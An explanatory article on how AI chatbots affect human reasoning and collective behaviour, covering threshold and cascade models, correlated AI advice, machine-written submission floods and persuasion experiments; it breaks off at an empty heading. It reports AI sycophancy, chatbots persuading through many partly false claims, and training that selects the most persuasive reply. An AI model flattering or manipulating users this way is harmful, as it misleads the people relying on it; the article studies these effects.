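# How AI systems affect human reasoning, collective behaviour and social stability

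## What does it mean for AI to affect how a society thinks and acts?

More than a billion people now turn to AI systems for information, advice or an argument, and researchers in psychology, political science and computer science have begun to study how the answers affect the people who read them. Some of this research examines what individuals believe after a conversation with an AI system, and how well they reason when it can do the reasoning for them. Other research concerns whole populations, where the fears are polarisation, mass error, unrest and violence. The two kinds of research rest on very different evidence. Experimenters can measure the opinions of a few thousand volunteers before and after they use a chatbot, but cannot run a similar experiment to test whether AI causes riots.

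### The vocabulary

A language model is an AI system, trained on large amounts of text, that responds to text with more text. For example, it can write the rest of a cover letter from the first line. A chatbot is a language model that a company offers for conversation. The best known is ChatGPT, from the American company OpenAI.

Persuasion means changing someone's attitude, belief or action through communication. If a friend talks you out of buying a motorcycle by showing you the accident figures, they have persuaded you. Manipulation is influence that works by deceiving people or bypassing their reasoning, as when a car dealer invents a second buyer to hurry you along. Some writers keep "persuasion" for appeals to reason, which makes manipulation its opposite. Others treat manipulation as one kind of persuasion. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) adopts this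 broader usage, partly because the obvious alternative, "influence", also includes coercion and exploitation. The broader usage also suits experiments, because researchers can't tell from a changed questionnaire answer whether an argument or a trick changed it.

Results are harder to interpret when a study treats persuasion and manipulation as the same thing. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), a technical report on the dangers of advanced models, counts any significant shift of opinion as successful "persuasion and manipulation". A chatbot that uses accurate figures to talk a man out of a false belief about vaccines therefore scores the same as one that uses invented figures to talk him into it. One model in the report's tests had a success rate of 98.8%, but we can't tell from this how often it manipulated anyone.

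Misinformation is false or misleading content, and it is called disinformation when someone spreads it to deceive. For example, an aunt who forwards last year's polling-station address in good faith spreads misinformation, while a campaign worker who sends it to the other side's voters to mislead them spreads disinformation. If an organisation plans the mailing and conceals its role, researchers call it an influence operation. The wording may be identical in all three cases, so no one can tell them apart from the text alone.

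Polarisation also has two senses. Issue polarisation is the distance between groups' positions on policy. It grows if one party's voters start to want a lower top tax rate while the other party's voters start to want a higher one. Affective polarisation is the dislike that members of one political camp feel for the other. A father who would hate his daughter to marry a supporter of the rival party shows this dislike, even if he and the supporter agree about taxes.

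An epistemic risk is a threat to people's ability, alone or together, to form accurate beliefs and reason well. In *AI Epistemic Risks*, Yang, Casper and colleagues (2026) apply the term mainly to humanity's collective capacity to do this, including its capacity to maintain a healthy information environment. A chatbot makes an error when it gives one traveller the wrong train time, but a town faces an epistemic risk if everyone stops checking timetables and no longer notices such errors.

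### The chain from exposure to harm

The fear that AI could destabilise a society is a claim about a sequence of events. An invented case shows the steps:

1. Exposure to AI. A woman asks a chatbot whether the tap water in her town is safe.
2. Change in one person's reasoning. The chatbot wrongly replies that the water contains lead, and she believes it.
3. Spread across many people. Her neighbours hear it from her, or put the same question to the same chatbot and get the same reply.
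4. Collective act. Several hundred residents blockade the waterworks.
5. Damage to social stability. Fights break out, and for years afterwards residents ignore every notice from the water company, including the true ones.

Each step from one stage to the next needs its own evidence. A good experiment can show that a conversation changes a belief, but it usually ends there, so it cannot show whether the volunteers repeated what they heard. A belief can also spread without leading to collective action. Most people who think their water is unsafe will buy bottled water, and whether a crowd forms may depend on how many others each person expects to see there, as threshold models describe. Collective action does not necessarily cause damage either, since societies live with strikes and marches and sometimes govern themselves better because of them.

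The full sequence can be unlikely even when the early steps are very likely. Let *p*₁ be the probability that exposure changes someone's reasoning, *p*₂ the probability that the change then spreads, and *p*₃ and *p*₄ the probabilities of the last two steps, each given that the step before it has happened. The probability of the full sequence is the product *p*₁*p*₂*p*₃*p*₄, which is about 0.07 if the first three are 0.9 and the last is 0.1. Conversely, a calm year does not show that chatbots changed no minds, because a later step may not have happened.

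Most of the evidence so far concerns the first step, AI changing what individuals believe. In experiments such as those in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), language models changed people's beliefs in conversation. A safety report from early 2026 found limited evidence that malicious actors were using AI to manipulate people outside experiments, or that internet users were widely sharing the resulting content, according to the Irish Examiner's *Seven takeaways from the latest artificial intelligence safety report*.

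The chain may leave out harms that don't require a crowd. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* (2026) describes seven ways AI can make institutions fail. Several of them, such as an "epistemic flood" and authority that no one can audit, concern the information an institution receives and how it makes decisions. Suppose a ministry asks for comments on a draft rule and receives two hundred thousand, most of them machine-written. It can no longer tell what the public wants, even though no citizen has changed her mind or joined a crowd. The product above therefore gives the probability of harm by only one route, and the total probability could be higher.

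### Three mechanisms

Yang and 29 co-authors, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the psychologist David Rand, propose three mechanisms that might drive people along the chain.

The first heading is persuasion and manipulation, which Yang and colleagues divide into deliberate misuse, such as political manipulation, incitement to crime and the escalation of conflict, and unintended harm. The main example of unintended harm is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate its user more than the facts warrant. For example, a man might show a chatbot his plan to quit his job and live off sports betting, and read in reply that the plan is bold and well thought out.

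The second mechanism is cognitive offloading, which means using a tool to do mental work such as remembering or reasoning. A shopping list is an old and harmless example. *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (2026) describes a further step, in which a person holds a claim mainly because an AI system endorsed it. Its simplest example is accepting a chatbot's word on which store to shop at. The paper distinguishes assisted cases, where the user engages with reasons and comparisons that the system supplies, from automated ones. It also distinguishes effects limited to a single decision from effects that change a person's surrounding beliefs. Most people would worry more about automated cases and about effects on surrounding beliefs.

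Yang and colleagues hold that AI lets people offload thinking in a qualitatively different way from earlier technologies, and that this risks cognitive decline. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the risks of human-like AI, is more cautious. It accepts that chatbots may extend offloading to writing, planning, evaluation and long stretches of problem-solving, but notes that losing skills through lack of practice is not unique to AI. It calls for long-term controlled studies before anyone draws causal conclusions about the role of human-like design. The claim that AI extends offloading to more kinds of task is easier to defend than the claim that it makes offloading qualitatively different, and the wider range alone could matter a good deal.

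The third mechanism is feedback loops, in which AI output shapes people, whose output then shapes later AI answers or later AI systems. A fast loop runs within a conversation. A social-media feed mostly chooses among existing posts, whereas a chatbot can rewrite its argument to fit what the user has just typed. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) suggests that this ties influence more closely to the user's responses, but presents this as a hypothesis about design and claims no measured effect. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) describes a slower loop through training data, in which people's writing and choices train a model, the model's advice shapes what people write and choose next, and the results train its successor. AI systems can also feed one another with no person in between. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) describes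 one system reporting a piece of news and others ingesting the report and passing it on.

Yang and colleagues write that such loops already drive homogenisation, a loss of variety in what people write, believe or consider, and may lead to fragmentation. Both can happen at once if the members of each group grow more alike while the groups drift apart, but someone who predicts both should say at which level each will appear. Otherwise, no finding could count against the prediction. Homogenisation can do harm even when the shared advice is good. *The social consequences of AI delegation* draws here on Kleinberg and Raghavan's idea of algorithmic monoculture, in which a single algorithm may make each decision-maker more accurate and still leave society worse off when many rely on it.

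Yang and colleagues argue that the three mechanisms likely amplify one another, compounding the risks. One possible path starts with a person who has stopped checking claims and is therefore easier to persuade of a false one. She repeats it online, and a later model trains on her post and offers the claim to others who have also stopped checking. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* adds that if AI agents produce more information than people can verify, people will need AI to sort it for them, and will grow more dependent on AI without anyone having chosen this. Each step is plausible, but the whole loop is still conjecture. *The social consequences of AI delegation* says that the closed loop, in which AI systems homogenise human output and then take it back in, has not been studied, and calls its long-run consequences "genuinely unknown". Yang and colleagues also think that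 AI could improve how people form beliefs to an unprecedented degree, though they do not expect this to happen by default.

### How many people use chatbots, and for what

OpenAI reported 900 million weekly ChatGPT users in February 2026 and more than 1.2 billion by early December, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, a Chinese article based on Bloomberg's reporting. At the end of July, less than four years after launching ChatGPT, the company had announced more than a billion active users, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026).

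Most of this use has no obvious connection to public affairs, and the figures for news are far smaller. The Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford, surveys almost 100,000 people in 48 markets each year. In the 2026 survey, 10% had used a chatbot for news in the past week, up from 7%, according to the University of Oxford's summary. Among people under 35, the share was about one in six, according to GIJN, a network of investigative journalists. The growth is uneven, and the trade publication Press Gazette reported no rise in Britain or the United States. *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low*, an article in The Decoder, reports from the same survey that 44% of those who use chatbots for news trust AI-generated news. Only 4% regularly click through to the original sources, so few are in a position to find out if the chatbot has garbled a story.

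For politics the best recent figures are American. AP-NORC, a polling centre of the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, interviewed 2,140 adults in late September 2026, some weeks before the midterm elections. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reported these shares:

| Had used or planned to use AI to | Share of US adults |
|---|---|
| learn about a candidate or a ballot issue | 21% |
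| find out how to vote | 12% |
| find out how to register | 10% |
| decide whom to vote for | 10% |

The 21% figure has a margin of sampling error of ±2.9 percentage points, so the true share is probably between about 18% and 24%. The question also groups people who had acted with people who only planned to, and some of the planners will not have followed through. Still, one adult in ten is a large number of voters to have considered asking an AI whom to vote for.

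### How to read an experiment

Usage figures don't measure the effects of AI, and comparing users with non-users is a poor way to find them. Gerlich, whose work is cited in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, found that frequent users of AI tools did worse on critical thinking. The tools may have weakened their thinking, or people who dislike hard thinking may use the tools more often, and either would produce the same correlation.

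Random assignment removes this ambiguity. Suppose researchers want to know whether a chatbot can win support for a new tram line. They recruit 2,000 people and randomly assign each to talk with a chatbot that argues for the tram or one that talks about pets. The pet group is the control group, which shows what opinions would have been without the argument. Because the assignment is random, the two groups should differ little in age, schooling or existing views on trams, so a clear gap in support afterwards can be attributed to the conversation about the tram.

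Everyone then rates the tram from 0 (strongly against) to 100 (strongly in favour). If the average is 54 in the first group and 50 in the control group, the effect is 54 − 50 = 4 percentage points. The term also covers a difference between two percentages, which is different from relative change. For example, chatbot use for news rose from 7% to 10%, which is an increase of three percentage points and a relative increase of 43%.

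The estimate also contains some error due to chance. If the standard deviation of individual ratings, a measure of how widely they scatter, is 25 points and each group has 1,000 members, the standard error of the difference is 25 × √(2/1,000), or about 1.1 points. Going roughly two standard errors either side of the estimated difference gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.8 to 6.2 points. This suggests that the tram conversation had some effect, but the top of the interval is about three times the bottom.

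Preregistration means publishing hypotheses and a planned analysis before collecting data, so that researchers can't measure many outcomes and then pick out one that looks significant by luck. If they test twenty independent outcomes, each with a one in twenty chance of a false alarm, they have a 64% chance of at least one false alarm when there are no real effects. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments on people answering hard questions with and without AI advice. Four were preregistered, and one of the five was a direct replication, which repeats the same test on new people. This gives good grounds for trusting the finding that access to AI made people less willing to decline to answer. The experiments used questions on which the AI's advice was wrong, which was a sensible way to separate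 reliance from accuracy, but it means that the errors they counted cannot show how often AI misleads people in ordinary use.

Everyone in an experiment's treatment group talks to the chatbot, but in ordinary life only some people would. If only the 21% in the AP-NORC poll had the tram conversation, and it moved them by an average of 4 points, opinion in the whole population would shift by 0.21 × 4, or about 0.8 points. The shift would be smaller if some chatbots didn't argue for the tram, if the effect faded, or if the people who seek out such conversations were harder to persuade than the volunteers. Talk among neighbours could make it larger.

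Averages also hide differences between individuals. An effect of 4 points could mean that all 1,000 people moved from 50 to 54, which would hardly change anyone's behaviour, or that 80 people moved from 50 to 100 and the other 920 did not move. An average effect of zero can hide issue polarisation, with half the group moving up 20 points and the other half down 20. In the experiments of Costello and colleagues, models that argued for a conspiracy theory and models that argued against it both shifted average belief substantially, but arguing against it produced more large changes in individuals. The average may be the right measure for a question about elections. Violence can take only a handful of people, so someone studying it needs to know how far the most affected participants moved, and in which direction.

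## How could changes in individual minds add up to collective harm?

If chatbots do shift their users' views by a few points, the effect on a town or country depends on how private beliefs combine. Social scientists had models of this decades before today's chatbots. We can't use these models to predict whether AI will cause harm, but they show what AI would have to change to cause it, and in some of them the population's average opinion hardly matters.

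### Waiting for others to go first

Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, offered an explanation for why crowds of similar people can behave very differently. In his model, each person has a threshold, the number of others who must join a riot before that person joins too. The risk of arrest falls as a riot grows, so even a cautious person may join once enough others are rioting.

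Suppose each of 100 people in a square will riot once a certain number of others have joined in, and these thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window unprompted, the person with threshold 1 joins in, then the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 riot. If the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the first person would still break the window, but the riot would end there because everyone else would be waiting for at least two rioters.

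The average threshold is 49.50 in the first crowd and 49.51 in the second, so no opinion poll could tell them apart. A crowd that is more willing to act can also do less. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020) describes a group in which everyone has a threshold of 1. They are all keen to act, but none of them does because nobody will go first.

If *F*(*x*) is the share of the crowd with a threshold of *x* or less, and *r*ₜ is the share already rioting at time *t*, then *r*ₜ₊₁ = *F*(*r*ₜ). The riot stops growing when *F*(*r*) = *r*. Granovetter applied this rule to 100 people whose thresholds follow a bell curve with a mean of 25. No more than about six people riot while the standard deviation of the thresholds is below roughly 12.2. When it passes that point, the number jumps to nearly 100, even though the mean is unchanged.

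AI could affect the outcome in this model by lowering particular people's thresholds or by changing how many rioters they think they see. Granovetter illustrates the second effect with a man whose threshold is 50%, in a crowd of 100 where 48 people are rioting. If he counts everyone equally, he stays out. But if he has 20 friends in the crowd, 15 of them are rioting, and he gives each friend twice the weight of a stranger, the riot looks to him like 63 out of 120, or 52.5%, and he joins. A social-media feed full of rioters' posts, or many AI-run accounts posing as supporters, might have the same effect.

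AI could also make riots more likely without changing anyone's threshold, if it spread false rumours that brought people into the street more often. Suppose each gathering independently has a 10% chance of becoming a large riot. A town with one gathering has a 90% chance of staying calm, while a town with ten has a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰).

In the model, a change in one person can prevent a riot as well as cause one. A chatbot that calms the one person with threshold 1 prevents a riot of 100 people, but nobody, including the company that runs the chatbot, knows who that person is.

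This extreme sensitivity depends partly on the odd assumption that people follow their thresholds exactly. Macy and Evtushenko ran simulations in which people sometimes joined too early, held back or dropped out, with an average error rate of about 3%. Each crowd had 100 people, with thresholds drawn from Granovetter's bell curve at its tipping point. Without errors, a quarter of the riots spread to nearly everyone and the rest stalled. When errors were added, every riot spread to everyone within 25 rounds, because someone eventually joined early and filled the gap in thresholds that would have stalled it. Riots in groups of ten remained unpredictable, but in groups of 1,000 they took only ten rounds to spread to everyone.

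So the average threshold matters more in a large crowd than the example of a single changed threshold suggests, and a general rise in anger could be more dangerous than making one person readier to riot. But these results come from simulated people, and neither paper fits its model to a real riot.

### Copying people who may know something

Granovetter's rioters join because larger numbers make rioting safer. People also follow others because those others may be better informed. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) showed that this can lead a whole population into error even if everyone reasons well. In an informational cascade, a person rationally makes the same choice as those before her, whatever her own evidence shows.

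Suppose the suspect tap water in the earlier town example is in fact clean. Each resident has a test kit that is right 60% of the time. Before testing, the residents think the water is equally likely to be clean or contaminated. They decide one after another whether to buy bottled water. Each can see what earlier residents chose but not their test results.

1. Ana's kit wrongly shows lead, so she buys bottles.
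2. Ben sees the bottles and works out what her kit showed. His own kit also shows lead, and he buys bottles too.
3. Carla's kit shows clean water. She counts two results for lead against one for clean, which makes lead 60% likely, and she buys bottles against her own evidence.
4. Dev realises that Carla would have bought bottles whatever her kit showed, so her purchase tells him nothing. He is in the same position as she was, and he buys bottles as well.

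Everyone after Dev does the same. The street's residents now drink bottled water because of two faulty tests, even though none of them acted foolishly.

If Ben's kit had shown clean water, his evidence would have balanced Ana's. *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, a 2021 review by Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, uses a version of the model in which he would then follow his own kit and Carla would start afresh. With kits of accuracy *p*, the chance that the street settles on the wrong answer is then (1 − *p*)² / (*p*² + (1 − *p*)²), which is 31% for *p* = 0.6. In the 1992 version, Ben tosses a coin, and the chance is about 37%. Yet if 101 residents pinned their results to a noticeboard, the majority of the results would be right about 98% of the time. The street does worse because residents see only each other's purchases, which don't always reveal what the kits showed.

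Cascades also break easily, because little evidence supports them. After Ana and Ben have bought their bottles, an onlooker should put the chance of lead at 69%. If a laboratory that is right 90% of the time then reports no lead, the chance falls to 20%, and the next resident should drink from the tap even if her kit shows lead. This is a reason to doubt that a false belief spread by copying will last, as long as people hear and trust the correction.

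To make cascades worse, AI would have to show people what others chose while hiding why. A chatbot that tells each new user "most households near you buy bottled water" would do this, and so would fake early buyers. A chatbot that passed on the actual test results would have the opposite effect. The 2021 review explains that cascades can disappear when people choose from a fine scale instead of saying yes or no, because small differences in their choices then reveal what they know. Cascades also disappear if a few people in the line may hold arbitrarily strong evidence.

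### Sharing an adviser

The 98% figure for the noticeboard comes from a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet, a French philosopher and mathematician, published in 1785. The theorem applies when a group votes on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct, and each member has the same chance of being right, above one half, with errors that are independent. As the group grows, the chance that the majority is right rises towards 100%. For 101 people who are each right 60% of the time, that chance is the sum of C(101, *k*) × 0.6ᵏ × 0.4¹⁰¹⁻ᵏ over all *k* from 51 to 101, where C(101, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* people are right.

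If all 101 copy one adviser, the group is only as accurate as the adviser. To study the cases in between, researchers let each person copy the adviser with some probability and otherwise judge alone, a model that Karge (2026), in *Bridging Dependence*, translates into ordinary correlations. It gives these results for our 101 people:

| Chance that each person copies the adviser | Majority correct, adviser right 60% of the time | Majority correct, adviser right 80% of the time |
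|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98% | 98% |
| 10% | 91% | 96% |
| 20% | 74% | 87% |
| 30% | 62% | 81% |
| 50% | 60% | 80% |
| 100% | 60% | 80% |

Most of the loss in accuracy occurs at low copying rates. When the adviser is wrong and each person has a 20% chance of copying it, each person is right with probability 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. Because this is below one half, the majority is more likely to be wrong than right, and adding voters makes a wrong majority more likely still. For people who are right 60% of the time on their own, this happens whenever the adviser is wrong and the copying rate is above one in six. Karge also shows that when the adviser and the voters are equally accurate, the correlation between any two votes is the square of the copying rate. A copying rate of 20% therefore produces a correlation of only 0.04, which is enough to reduce the group's accuracy from 98% to 74%.

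No real society starts from 98% accuracy, however. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), even voters who never speak to each other share evidence, language and ways of thinking, so they tend to make the same mistakes. The entry rejects as untenable the theorem's conclusion that crowds are infallible. In this model, AI does harm only if it adds to the dependence that newspapers and television had already created, or replaces a good shared source with a worse one. It could also help by replacing a bad source with a better one. If a town's voters copy a newspaper 30% of the time, and the newspaper is right 60% of the time, the town gets 62% of its decisions right. It would do better if they copied a chatbot that is right 80% of the time.

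Individuals can also benefit from AI advice. In an experiment reported in *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), people made judgements about income, reoffending and dating, first alone and then with advice from a panel of AI systems. With three advisers, their accuracy rose in most cases. This result is about individual accuracy, so it doesn't rule out algorithmic monoculture.

In *Safe Models Do Not Guarantee Safe Societies*, Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) concede that voters were never independent, but argue that AI assistants make their errors coincide more than the media did. People watch the news and then do something else, whereas an assistant may help with work, private decisions and small talk all day. Rivals can also attack a newspaper's errors in public, while nobody else sees a private chat. The argument is reasonable, but it compares how people use the two sources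 without measuring how much either makes their errors coincide.

Asking several chatbots would restore some independence if they made different mistakes. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, gave three older models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus whose answers had since become known. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 that Spiro cites as typical for human forecasters. The figure probably overstates how far the models share a bias, because shared ignorance also makes errors correlate. For example, two forecasters who answer "50%" to every question have perfectly correlated errors.

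Spiro then looked for the same errors in people. On 179 questions that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT, human forecasts moved towards the models' answers, but movement towards the truth explained the shift. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated, and its subjects were skilled forecasters who were far more accurate than the models. It therefore provides little evidence about people who ask a chatbot because they don't know the answer.

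Shared errors also make agreement less informative. Three independent advisers who are each right 80% of the time will all be wrong together in 0.8% of cases (0.2³), but three identical advisers will all be wrong in 20%. The user sees the same unanimous answer either way. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) adds that good independent panels often disagree. With 20 advisers who are each right 90% of the time, the majority is almost never wrong, yet at least two advisers dissent about 61% of the time. Someone who trusts only unanimous panels would reject much good advice and might still accept an error that the advisers share.

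### Small shifts and rare extremes

If a few people are enough to cause violence, even a small shift across a whole population could matter. Suppose that readiness for political violence follows a normal distribution, and that only people more than three standard deviations above the mean are dangerous. They make up 0.135% of the population, or 1,350 people in a city of a million. If AI raised everyone's readiness by 0.1 standard deviations, the same threshold would be 2.9 standard deviations above the new mean, and about 0.187% of people, or nearly 1,870, would exceed it. The number of dangerous people would rise by almost 40%, though a survey could easily miss the shift that caused it.

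The calculation assumes that everyone shifts equally, which is doubtful. People near the extreme may distrust chatbots or hold their views too firmly to budge. They may also be the ones who talk to a chatbot for hours every night. Small differences of this kind can reverse the result:

| Change in the mean | Change in the spread | Share beyond the old danger line |
|---|---|---|
| none | none | 0.135% |
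| up 0.1 standard deviations | none | 0.187% |
| up 0.1 standard deviations | 5% narrower | 0.113% |
| none | 5% wider | 0.214% |

In the third row, the average person becomes more violent, but the number of dangerous people falls. In the last row, the average effect is zero, but the number of dangerous people rises by almost 60%.

Ordinary opinion scales couldn't show such a tail. In the tram example, with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 25, three standard deviations above the mean would be 125 on a scale that stops at 100. Researchers would instead have to measure something closer to readiness to act, and they would need a very large sample to find enough people at the extreme. They would also have to show that the bell curve fits the extreme, since a curve that describes most people well can be badly wrong about the most extreme one in a thousand.

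### Harm to institutions

The Toronto group's later draft, *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, bases a wider theory on aggregation. It defines sociopolitical risks as threats to a society's ability to form shared judgements about common problems and act on them through accountable institutions. In this account, institutions take in demands from the public, process them, and report back in a form that people can understand and contest. AI does damage when it weakens the links between these stages, even if each output is harmless on its own.

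Two of the seven dangers concern belief. The first is that reliance on a few similar models narrows the range of arguments and framings that people encounter in public. The second is that personalised assistants harden the views each user already has. The February draft had suggested that users' beliefs might eventually converge on the models' own political leaning. By March the group expressly denied claiming that AI would convert whole populations to one ideology, and limited the first danger to framings. This narrower claim is easier to defend and is compatible with the second danger, since people can describe a problem in the same words while disagreeing more stubbornly about what to do.

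A third danger is a flood of machine-written submissions, like the one the ministry received in the earlier example. Writing to a government office used to take effort, which kept the number of submissions close to what its staff could read. Suppose an office has five officials who can each read 40 comments a day. The office can keep up with 180 comments a day, but if AI tools raise the number to 260, it falls behind by 60 a day and has 3,000 unread after 50 working days. Better-behaved models would not help, because the problem is the number of comments, and each may come from a real citizen with a real complaint.

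Each sender also has a reason to write more if an office notices whoever writes most, but when they all do, everyone waits longer. Officials can no longer judge commitment from a polished letter, as they once might have, because good writing no longer shows that the sender spent much time on it.

The group's real example of a flood involved no advanced AI. After the 2020 election, activists sent American election offices so many public records requests that Maricopa County in Arizona had to move staff from running elections to finding documents. The case shows that a determined group can overwhelm an office by hand, but not how much AI adds, which depends on whether the effort required had held other groups back.

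Filters can reduce the load, but they also block some genuine letters. Suppose officials receive 1,000 letters from citizens and 9,000 from a machine, and their software catches 95% of the machine's letters but wrongly rejects 5% of the citizens'. Officials then have 1,400 letters to read instead of 10,000, but 450 of those are still the machine's, and 50 letters from citizens go unread. The Toronto group fears that offices will go further and introduce complicated forms or paid fast lanes, which would favour people with money and time.

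### What pushes the other way

All these models leave out forces that could keep the harm small, such as competition between persuaders. If AI moves half the population up by 0.1 standard deviations and the other half down by the same amount, the average doesn't change, and the share beyond the danger line rises only from 0.135% to about 0.142%. That is an increase of about 5%, compared with the earlier 40%.

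Opposing influences cancel out less reliably when people in a crowd react to one another. In Granovetter's example, 100 people in a square each join a riot once a set number of others have, and these thresholds run from 0 to 99. If one person's threshold rises from 1 to 2 and another's falls from 50 to 49, the average stays the same, but the riot shrinks from 100 people to one. Opposing influences must also reach similar numbers of people to cancel out. Two parties can buy equal amounts of advertising, but if the most popular chatbot is biased, there may be no opposing influence that reaches as many people.

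People also resist having their opinions changed. The Toronto group cites a study of the 1940 American presidential election, which found that the media mostly strengthened opinions voters already held, and it accepts that later fears about online "filter bubbles" were overstated. It expects chatbots to have more influence because they can answer a person's particular doubts. But it expects them to harden opinion across a society only if three conditions hold together: chatbots displace sources that exposed people to disagreement, their memory and personalisation features become widespread, and companies gain more from keeping users than from correcting them.

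Competition among AI companies may also work against uniformity. A company that wants its model to make scientific discoveries needs it to produce unusual ideas. The Toronto group agrees but expects this pressure to be weak in law, government and everyday advice, where users often prefer a safe answer.

Institutions can also change how they gather public opinion. Instead of inviting unlimited letters, a ministry can ask people to vote on short statements and look for proposals that opposing camps both support, or it can consult a randomly selected panel of citizens. Sending 10,000 letters gains nothing under either system. The voting system still has to verify that each participant is a real person, or fake voters will flood it.

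## How far can an AI system change someone's mind in conversation?

Experiments support part of the Toronto group's view that chatbots will sway people more than the mass media did because they can answer individual doubts. A live conversation with an AI system changes opinions more than a fixed message does, and by 2026 AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters in text chats. But giving a model information about the person it is talking to makes it only slightly more persuasive. Its advantage seems to come mostly from the number of factual claims it can produce in a few minutes, and many of those claims are wrong.

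### When AI and people were level

In 2023 Huang and Wang combined the results of 121 randomised experiments with almost 54,000 participants. According to the summary in *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?*, AI and human communicators were equally good at changing people's perceptions, attitudes and behaviour, but AI was worse at changing what people intended to do. The experiments covered formats as different as AI newscasts and live chat. ChatGPT had only come out in late 2022, so we can learn little from the experiments about current chatbots.

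Messages written by GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, raised American voters' support for a smoking ban or stricter gun laws by about 2–4%, but comparisons with human-written messages gave mixed results, according to *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* (2024). In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) gave GPT-4 data about each reader, but the messages it tailored were no more persuasive than its generic ones. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found no clear gain from tailoring a message or from letting people reply. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025), a conversation with Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet was no more persuasive than a 30- to 60-second campaign advertisement.

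Larger experiments with newer models, however, found that conversation persuades more than a written message. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) compared conversations with 200-word messages from the same models. Conversation moved opinions 2.9 points further with GPT-4o (41% more) and 3.6 points further with GPT-4.5 (52% more). A small experiment can easily miss a difference of this size. In a design as simple as the tram example, with 300 people in each group, the standard error is about 2 points, so a true difference of 3 points would usually not be statistically significant.

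### What makes a model persuasive

Hackenburg and colleagues studied which features of an AI system make it persuasive. They collected 76,977 responses from British adults, who discussed 707 political issues with 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, talked with a model instructed to argue for it, and rated it again. They could leave after two exchanges, but on average they stayed for seven, or about nine minutes. The conversations raised agreement by an average of 9.4 percentage points compared with a control group.

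The team varied the models' size, instructions and post-training. In post-training, developers adjust a model's behaviour after it has learned from a large body of text.

| Change to the AI system | Added persuasive effect, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in training | 1.6 |
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of August 2024 version | 3.5 |
| Picking the most persuasive of several drafts, open models | 2.3 |
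| Picking the most persuasive of several drafts, commercial models | 0.6 |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Information about the user | 0.4 |

The two versions of GPT-4o were probably the same size and differed in their post-training. Switching between them changed persuasiveness by more than the 3.2 points the team estimated for training a model with a hundred times more computing power.

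The team trained a copy of GPT-4o on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how far a reply would shift the reader's opinion. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This kind of post-training raised persuasiveness by up to 51%. It raised the effect of a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points to about 9, level with the older GPT-4o. Anyone can download that model and run it on modest equipment, so a large company's safeguards wouldn't stop someone from training it to produce propaganda.

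The model's instructions also affected how persuasive it was. A model told to use facts and evidence moved people by 10.6 points, 27% more than the 8.3 points for one told simply to be as persuasive as possible. Storytelling and other techniques from the psychology of persuasion were less effective than facts and evidence. Two of them, drawing out a person's views before arguing and appealing to that person's moral values, did worse than giving the model no strategy.

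The weak result for personalisation is harder to interpret. The team tried giving the model the person's starting opinion and reasons, training it on conversations that included personal details, and using those details to pick among drafts. None of these methods added more than 1 point. But a chatbot can respond to what a user types even without personal data. If a man writes that he opposes a new bypass because of the noise, any competent model will talk about noise barriers. Personal data may have added little to these conversations because they already supplied most of what mattered. It might still help a campaign choose whom to contact.

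Hackenburg and colleagues attribute most of these differences to information density, the number of checkable factual claims in a conversation. When told to use facts, the newer GPT-4o made more than 25 such claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other instructions. Each additional claim was associated with an increase of about 0.3 points in persuasion. Information density accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness across all experimental conditions, and 75% among commercial models.

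This explanation doesn't fit every model. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, gave newer systems the same kind of instruction and found no overall benefit. With GPT-5, the share of people who adopted the chatbot's position rose by 20.4 percentage points under a plain instruction to persuade, but by only 11.0 under the instruction to use information. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the increases were 17.4 and 20.3 points, a difference well within the margin of error. Across 4,790 conversations, opinions shifted more when the chatbot urged people to do something, such as ring their representative, but not when it cited sources and figures. Chen and colleagues warn against reading this as cause and effect. A chatbot may suggest a phone call because the user has already been persuaded.

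Making many claims is one good way to persuade people, and it was the best way in the British experiments, but GPT-5 evidently had another. It is also possible that the instruction to use facts made GPT-5 duller or more tiring to read, in which case the facts themselves would be no less persuasive.

### More claims, more errors

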